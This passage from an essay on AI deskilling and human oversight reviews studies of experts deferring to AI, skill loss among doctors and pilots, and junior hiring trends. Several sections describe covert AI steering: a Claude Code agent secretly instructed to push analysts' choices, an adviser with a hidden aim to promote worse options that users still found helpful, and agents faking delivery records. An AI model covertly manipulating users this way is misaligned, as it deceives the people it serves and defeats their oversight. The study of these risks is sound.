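Some recent work on AI uses the same distinction. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) counts human approval as real only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and overrule the recommendation. Otherwise approval risks becoming a formality, and the approver may take the blame for results they couldn't control. The paper adds that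 giving people explanations or confidence scores has not reliably improved how well they and the AI perform together.

### Where the next experts come from

A company could keep its finance director in practice, but it would still have to replace her when she retires. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Junior staff in many professions learn by doing routine work, and AI agents can now do much of it. If a company gives that work to the agents and stops hiring juniors, nobody there will gain the expertise to check the agents later.

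The effect can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose it takes ten years to train an expert, who then works for thirty, and a profession stops hiring juniors today. For ten years the number of experts doesn't change, because people already in training keep qualifying. After that it drops by a thirtieth of the original number each year. If the profession notices the problem in year 15 and immediately starts hiring again, the first new experts arrive in year 25, by which time the number of experts has halved.

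AI is changing so fast that a shortage in 25 years may not matter much. Misaligned systems might do their damage long before then, or somebody might have solved the problem by then. The pipeline matters sooner in jobs that people learn in a year or two and often leave, which probably include those in a payments department.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that knowledge can decline even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. In its economic model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's skill. Machines do some of the routine tasks, novices do the rest, and the best experts pass their methods on to several novices at once.

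If machines can do more of the routine work, the best experts need fewer novices for each job. The novices they no longer hire go to less skilled experts, who can now afford to operate. Output rises straight away, but the novices who moved learn from worse teachers and later become worse teachers themselves. For example, if an excellent clerk used to train four juniors and now trains two, while a mediocre clerk trains the other two, all four still have jobs but only two will become excellent.

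The novices would like to pay for a place with the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against know-how that no lender could verify or seize. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable. In Ide's model, this can leave present and future generations worse off in total than if nobody had adopted the technology.

Automation can also have the opposite effect if it saves the best experts enough supervision time to take on more work and train more novices than before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but calls it preliminary. His model is about economic growth and contains no misaligned AI, so it supports the argument about staff only if the know-how that makes people productive also helps them check a machine. That seems likely for clerks who know their suppliers, but less certain for work that AI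 does quite differently from people.

### What the employment data show

The best-known evidence on junior jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. By then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew.

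Most of the gap came from reduced hiring, not from people leaving. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Employment of young workers also fell in occupations built on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, while experienced workers did well in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge. This is roughly what we would expect if employers were keeping their experts but no longer training replacements.

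But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call the findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, although the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and fell behind only after that.

In France too, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the drop at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Terminations also fell, and total employment at companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other companies. So the people who could notice AI misbehaviour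 today are mostly still in their jobs, but there may be a shortage of people to succeed them.

The Canadian evidence is less worrying. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), an earlier Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The agency's November 2026 study found little evidence that AI caused a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. A generally weak job market for young people could explain that fall, and might explain some of the fall elsewhere too.

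None of these studies measures what young workers learn. If Ide is right, counting junior jobs could miss the damage, because novices may keep their jobs but lose their best teachers. A fall in hiring could also do little harm if the remaining juniors learn faster with AI's help. The data make it plausible that fewer people in the United States and France are starting careers that lead to expertise, but they can't show that fewer are becoming experts.

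### Earlier technologies also ended skills

The argument about replacing staff with AI concerns whether anyone can still check the machine. People have lost skills to machines many times without disaster. Hardly anyone can use a slide rule now, for example, and engineering is no worse for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that in earlier waves of technology people stayed employed and real wages rose, because human abilities are so general. That is some comfort about jobs, but it doesn't address whether people will keep the skills they need to supervise AI.

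The reply works when people no longer need the old skill to check the new tool. Someone who can't do long division can check a calculator with another from a different maker. Arithmetic has one right answer, and a calculator doesn't give wrong answers because they look good to its owner. If it breaks, the second calculator can do the work, so no one needs to remember the old method. People still need a rough sense of how big the answer should be, so they notice when they have typed an extra zero, and schools still teach that.

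AI now writes formal mathematical proofs, and a small, well-understood program can check every step. A mathematician who could never have found such a proof can therefore rely on it, as long as she makes sure that it proves the statement she had in mind. A program cannot check a contract this way because it has no complete list of what the contract should contain, and lawyers learn to notice what is missing largely by drafting contracts. The World Economic Forum article raises the question of when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI drafts would lose the ability to notice a strategic omission.

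The same article points out that calculators took a generation to weaken people's mental arithmetic, while AI has overtaken experts on some tests within a few years. Schools and professions had decades to work out which parts of arithmetic still mattered, but companies that adopt AI agents have much less time to learn which employee skills they still need. Fast progress could also bring better tools for checking the AI's work.

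In a payments department, whether a supervisor needs experience of the work depends on the records. Someone who has never approved an invoice can find missing deliveries by checking warehouse records that the AI payment agents can't edit, but can't spot an inflated price that way. If the only evidence of a delivery is that the agents marked it as received, the company still needs a clerk who remembers, for example, that the supplier went bankrupt in March.

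## Controlled experiments: noticing AI errors and working without AI

If Bainbridge's account of plant operators also applies to people who work with AI, those people should tend to accept the AI's decisions and do worse once it is gone. Researchers have begun to test both predictions with current AI tools, usually by randomly assigning people to different versions of an assistant or to none. Random assignment makes these experiments the best evidence that AI causes either effect. But most last an hour or less, and none follows an organisation as it loses staff.

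### Experts who adopt an agent's preferences

In October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reported a trial in which 50 data analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate whether an advisory service had made farms more productive. The farms belonged to an invented cooperative whose board was deciding whether to extend the service to all members or end it. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, 65% of the analysts had a graduate degree or at least six years' experience. All the analysts had passed a test on causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect.

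The task required the analysts to make four choices, each with two defensible options. They had to decide whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*), which statistical method to use, which farms to include, and whether to give large farms more weight. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points.

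According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice, and the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option. It was also instructed to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position. The analysts didn't know about any of this.

They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The baseline is 50%, whatever the analysts would have preferred on their own, because someone who ignores the agent will still match a coin flip half the time. If the analysts followed the agent in a share f of their choices and ignored it in the rest, the expected rate of agreement is

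f + (1 − f)/2

This equals 86% when f is 72%. On this reading, the coin settled nearly three quarters of the choices.

When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, 60% of them switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to another Chinese news article, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

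The agent also argued for a final recommendation, but that had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation mostly through the four earlier choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service using only the options the agent had favoured in those choices, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who read only the recommendation would have had little to object to, because it followed sensibly from the analysis.

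Asking the analysts wouldn't have helped the manager much either. They correctly recalled most of their choices, but over half felt they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options in this trial were defensible and the agent argued honestly, so following it wasn't a mistake. The trial therefore measures how readily experts defer to an AI, not how often they would miss false data or a bad argument. No participants worked with a human assistant, so we don't know whether a persuasive colleague would have had the same effect. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

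By ordinary standards, the agent seems to have improved the work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it, with median times of 65 and 90 minutes respectively. But the comparison group was 11 people who had chosen not to use AI, so these percentages represent about three flawed analyses out of 50 and six out of 11, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. A company that saw such figures would still have good reason to give its analysts the agent, and it could not tell from them that a coin toss had decided most of the choices.

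An organisation might have a second analyst repeat the work, but this would help less if both analysts used the same agent. If analysts working without AI split evenly between the two options for each choice, two of them would agree on all four choices one time in 16. Two analysts using agents with the same preferences would agree on each choice 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), and on all four about a third of the time. Their manager might take this agreement as confirmation. The researchers warned that such a false consensus could make AI safety reviews less independent.

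### Advice that is wrong

Other experiments have tested what people do when an AI recommends a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI adviser. One group had a neutral adviser. Another had an adviser with secret instructions to promote a worse option, a hidden aim that is a simple form of misalignment. A third group's adviser had the same hidden aim and also used established persuasion techniques.

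The two misaligned advisers raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight times. The shift was up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones. Most people still found the misaligned advisers helpful. For financial decisions, 87% and 79% of users said so, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. A company that relied on user satisfaction to find misaligned systems would probably miss these.

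The participants were not experts in fitness trackers, and a professional with time to check would presumably do better. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested doctors and other clinicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one version of the experiment, the AI listed treatment plans to consider. When it listed poor plans, clinicians rejected them in most cases, but they chose one 17.8% of the time, about ten times as often as clinicians without AI (1.8%).

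In another version, the AI listed plans to avoid. When it wrongly warned against a good plan, the share of clinicians who chose that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. This influence could be especially hard to notice afterwards, because the record would show a treatment that the clinician chose without an AI recommendation. Each version had only three cases with poor advice, so the exact percentages may depend heavily on those cases.

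Being very good at a task may not protect people either. An article in The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers with the aid, although six is a very small sample. The same article mentions an experiment without AI, in which researchers gave estate agents manipulated listing prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students, but the agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it. The habit of deferring without realising it is therefore older than AI, and organisations that keep their staff will still have to deal with it.

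### Observers who can report wrongdoing

The argument for keeping staff also depends on people's willingness to report what they see. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which somebody reports die rolls and can profit by lying, here at a charity's expense. In the first part, 600 people acted as managers. Each told an agent, either another person or one of three language models, how strongly to put profit ahead of accuracy. Managers made more unethical requests of the AI agents than of the human agents, and delegating to AI did more harm to the charity.

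The researchers then let 300 observers pay their own money to flag a manager's instruction. A flag cancelled the manager's gain and gave it to the charity. The more unethical an instruction was, the more often observers flagged it, and it made no difference whether the manager had sent it to a person or an AI. Because the AI agents received more unethical instructions, instructions to them drew more flags, enough to fully offset the harm from delegating to AI.

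This supports the premise that it matters who is watching, and counts against the worry that people will overlook wrongdoing because a machine carries it out. But a person had written the wrongdoing into an instruction, so the observers didn't have to discover it. Their flags also took effect automatically, with no need to convince a manager, and flagging cost them a known sum of money instead of putting their jobs at risk. The experiment therefore tested whether people will speak up, but not whether they would notice the problem or be heard.

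The result applies most directly to the finance director who tells his payment agents to pay his brother's sham supplier. A clerk who saw that instruction might well report it. If the agents had instead learned by themselves to record deliveries that never happened, there would be no instruction to see. An AI monitor could also read the director's instructions and might flag just as many. The result covers only human observers, so we can't tell from it which would do better.

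### Learning a new tool with AI

People often need to know how work should look to notice a fault in what an AI produces, and those who learn a job with AI may never acquire that knowledge. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to complete two short programming tasks with Trio, a package of code that helps a program do several things at once and that none of them had used before. Half had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which would write the full solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

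The engineers with AI took about 23 minutes on average and those without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, all 26 engineers with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

On the quiz, the AI group averaged about 50%, which was 4.15 points out of 27 lower than the group without AI. The paper gives the gap as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01), so if the scores followed a bell curve, the average engineer without AI did better than about 77% of the AI group.

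The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code) and smallest on questions about reading code. Engineers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned. Debugging is also the skill people need most when they check AI-written code.

Engineers without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so the problem isn't limited to people at the start of their careers. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but the paper lists 29 of the 52 as having at least seven years of coding experience. The problem could also affect an experienced engineer who learns their company's new system by asking an agent to do the work.

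The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how people used the chatbot.

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked for code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
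| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

Those who asked the chatbot only about concepts scored about as well as the engineers without AI and took no longer. The groups were tiny, though. People also chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with.

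The quiz came straight after the task, and Anthropic acknowledges that the result doesn't settle whether people's skills differ in the longer term. The chatbot is also out of date, since current agents can write, run and correct code with little help. Shen and Tamkin didn't test such agents, but they expect, plausibly, that people would learn even less when using them because they wouldn't have to think about what to ask.

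### Taking the AI away

Returning work to people also requires them to cope when the AI stops. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked on 12 fraction problems, some people with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others without AI. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so people could type "answer?" and get one immediately. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

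The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension. The table shows how people did on the final problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, without earlier AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
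| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying answers. This removed a quarter of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more of the weak students remained in the AI group. The improved experiment tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

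In the improved experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for the group without AI. All three groups had scored about the same on the test at the start. The people who got answers scored 10 percentage points lower at the end than on that first test, while the group without AI barely changed.

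The experiments don't show an established skill wearing away, because people don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change how long people expect a task to take, so working alone feels like more effort. The AI group also got less practice, because the other group had just solved a series of similar problems without AI. And participants earned about $3 for the online task whatever they answered, so they had little reason to persist compared with a clerk who has an unpaid supplier on the phone.

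Other experiments give a more mixed picture. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, which it describes as a supervised test of 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on what people learned.

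These results suggest that people learn less when the AI does the part of the work that would have taught them something, not that any use of AI makes people less skilled. They are relevant to replacing staff because an agent that replaces a clerk takes over that part of the work. The experiments mostly measured learning and effort over minutes. The best-known evidence that experienced people lose a skill after months with AI comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, and it isn't experimental.

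### Design changes that preserve skill

If the effect depends on how people use AI, a change in the tool might prevent it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 people practise fractions and then take a test without AI. Most of them practised with an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if they asked for it. Some of these people saw feedback between problems on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. Some earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no AI or only general guidance, but 1 point if they had asked for the full answer. Others had both features or neither, and one group had no AI.

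The feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for complete answers (an odds ratio of 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (an odds ratio of 1.51). For example, effects of this size would lower a 50% rate of asking for complete answers to 32% and raise a 70% rate of solving the problem to 78%. The researchers found no evidence that the points affected either outcome.

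This result is stronger than the comparisons between people who chose to ask for hints and people who chose to ask for answers, because the feedback was assigned at random. The feedback caused people to do better, perhaps by making them ask for fewer answers, or perhaps only by reminding them that a test was coming and that they should try harder.

Another option is to restrict what the assistant will do. Maier and colleagues describe a field experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted ChatGPT did better in maths practice but worse in a later exam than students without it. Restrictions that steered a second group towards hints prevented the worse exam results. Stanford SCALE lists a 2026 study of an undergraduate statistics course in which students who used AI with guidance scored up to 16.42 points higher on unaided quizzes than students who used it without guidance. This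 was an association, so the guidance may not have caused the difference. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already offer learning modes that ask guiding questions.

However, restrictions can discourage weaker learners, and people can get around them by opening another assistant. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25% still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to another platform, where they could record people's screens. An employer that wants its staff to practise without AI may face the same difficulty, particularly if it also rewards them for speed.

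More ambitious designs remain proposals. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, want assistants to let learners make and revise their own attempts. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, suggest AI feedback that makes users think critically, and tools that encourage people to use them less. They see no apparent economic reason for AI companies to encourage less use. In a keyword search of papers from the leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025, they found none on deskilling. An employer has more reason than an AI company to care about deskilling, but only if it expects its staff may need to do the work again.

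Most of these designs help people who are still learning. For experts, the paper on the Claude Code trial suggests that an agent could ask for the user's view before giving its own, or present the best case for both options. Asking first may not be enough, since 60% of the analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed. Presenting both cases would help if the agent is honest, but a misaligned agent could deliberately weaken one.

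A company could also give two analysts agents instructed to argue for opposite options. Under the same assumptions as before, the analysts would disagree on about three quarters of the choices, which would show their manager which choices depended on the agent. But a company that brought in agents to reduce its staff may not want to pay for a second analyst.

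## Field studies of doctors and pilots

To find out whether people lose a skill they have practised for decades, researchers have to study professionals at work as a machine takes over part of their job. The best-known attempt with current AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search a patient's bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. During the procedure, AI tools draw a box on the video around anything that looks like a polyp.

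### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The clinics were taking part in a larger trial, so the tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. This let the researchers measure how well doctors worked without AI during months when they often had it. A clinic that used the tool every day would have had no such figures, so it could not have noticed a decline in how well its doctors worked without the tool.

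The researchers compared procedures from the three months before the AI tool arrived with those the same doctors did without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

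Once the tool arrived, doctors used it on randomly chosen days, but the comparison between the months before and after its arrival was not randomised. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore explain the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and a different mix of patients. The mix probably did change, because Poland suspended its colon cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 before the tool arrived to 1,382 after.

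The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. But they didn't know the reason for the colonoscopy for more than a third of patients, and they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. If the doctors were hurrying to clear the waiting lists, they could have missed more adenomas without losing any skill.

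Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with the AI switched on, which is lower than their rate before they had AI, although the difference could be due to chance. This is odd because AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that the paper cites. A change in the patients would explain why detection fell both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

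It is also unclear how much the fall would matter to patients. The average number of adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance (p = 0.071), and the number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly changed. Much of the overall fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors. The women's detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The clinics with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their rates that autumn had been unusually high by chance.

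Even if AI did cause the fall, three months of part-time use seems too short for someone with 28 years of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when they had an AI tool. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder interpretation, called skill reallocation, in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In this interpretation, doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and pay more attention to other things, such as inspecting the whole surface of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the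 AI is absent or misleading. They recommend regular periods with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and two of his co-authors wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

### A Norwegian trial with a different result

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after their use of an AI tool. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies, and the table shows how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

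| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After they stopped using it, their results were about the same as at the start, after accounting for differences between the doctors. The experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly at any stage. Three of the six did somewhat worse at the end than at the beginning, and three did better.

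This neither confirms nor refutes the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after they had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the effect could be real but disappear soon after doctors stop using the tool. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would miss a decline limited to small growths. Such a decline would fit the steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate decline. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Finally, AI didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

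However, another study counts against the idea that detection without AI drops when AI is in use elsewhere. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. According to Pedersen and colleagues' summary, detection without AI held steady, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster than before. But ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden a loss of skill.

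The colonoscopy studies give weak support for a temporary lapse and almost none for a lasting loss of skill. A temporary lapse could still make AI misbehaviour harder to notice, because a supervisor has to be alert while the AI is running. It would matter less for taking work back, since the skill would return. But these doctors performed every colonoscopy themselves, with or without AI help. A clerk whose work goes to an AI agent gets no such practice, so airline pilots, who have spent decades monitoring autopilots, are a closer comparison.

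### What pilots retain and what they forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers took away different parts of the automation to see which skills the pilots had kept.

The pilots' hand-flying skills had mostly held up, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off. With both off during the simulated arrival, the 16 pilots strayed from one of 48 assigned courses and five of 48 assigned altitudes. With the autopilot on, they strayed from no courses and one altitude, but the differences could be due to chance.

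The pilots did much worse at navigation. Normally a flight computer tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new part of the route. When the pilots had to do this themselves with older radio equipment, only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Most could still operate the equipment, but they lost track of where they were or what came next. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. None of the pilots had practised this kind of navigation recently.

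The researchers also planted instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have alerted the pilots to them. When an altimeter malfunctioned, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. But five never checked the other altimeters, which were working, and all five drifted off their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who did check. In another test, every airspeed reading was wrong, and 15 of the 16 pilots set off a warning that they were close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Half of the 16 set it off at least four times.

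These pilots were good at noticing that something was wrong but much worse at working out what it was and what to do. An organisation could have the same trouble with an AI agent. A supervisor might well notice that the invoices look strange, but would also need to know which records to compare and which explanations to rule out.

The simulator study tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how good they had been before. The pilots also had less help than they would in a real crew, because the co-pilot worked for the researchers and wouldn't point out problems. But Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study that did measure a decline. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well, but their ability to remember procedures, keep track of position and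 recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. American rules reflect this difference. Casner and colleagues explain that the rules allowed a pilot without passengers to fly by sight after almost two years without flying, but to fly on instruments after a gap of only six months.

Pilots' hand-flying skills can weaken without practice. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 57 Airbus pilots on an approach and landing without the usual automated guidance. Their performance differed significantly with their level of practice and training.

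Almost all of a payments clerk's work is of the kind that pilots forget fastest: keeping track of orders, remembering procedures and working out why something doesn't add up. In the invented model of the payments department, the company's chance of being able to take the work back halved every 12 months. The aviation studies can't supply the real figure, because they measure the abilities of individuals rather than organisations. But they suggest that people who stop doing such work could need retraining within months.

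### Does practice bring the skills back?

Casner told Inside Science that for reasoning and troubleshooting, "it's use it or lose it". His results suggest that the kind of practice matters. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better with the planted faults than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues think this may be because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. Similarly, a company that rehearsed paying its suppliers during a power cut would not teach anyone to recognise false delivery checks.

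Pilots may also be able to keep their skills by closely following what the automation does. In the simulator, pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation between pilots. Their minds wandered 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5% when they had to navigate themselves. The link between mind-wandering and errors is only a correlation among 16 people, and weaker pilots may be more prone to daydreaming. Like Bainbridge, Casner and colleagues also doubt whether people can learn to stay attentive to a system that hardly ever fails.

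Regulators have settled on practice. In the United States, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), advice to airlines from the Federal Aviation Administration, makes every pilot responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft by hand, including pilots who aren't at the controls at the time. It asks airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. The guidance isn't binding, although airlines do have to train pilots in the subjects it covers. The FAA had already issued alerts about manual flying in 2013 and 2017, according to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*

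The simulator studies predate the 2022 guidance, so they can't show whether it has worked. They do suggest that hand-flying alone has limited benefit, because a pilot who switches off the autopilot but leaves the flight computer on is mainly practising the skill that lasts best anyway. To stay good at navigation, pilots would sometimes have to fly without the computer too.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night and in turbulence, while the captain was resting.

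The airspeed displays were wrong for about a minute at most, and the crew could probably have waited out the fault by holding the aircraft steady. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and he didn't recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the co-pilots had taken over.

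Nobody had properly taught these pilots how to handle the situation, so their deskilling came from never learning the skill rather than from forgetting it. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. Pilots don't normally fly by hand at cruising height, so their daily work couldn't make up for the missing training.

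The aircraft also made the problem harder to understand. The crew got no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computer then treated its other measurements as invalid. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning could start again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped.

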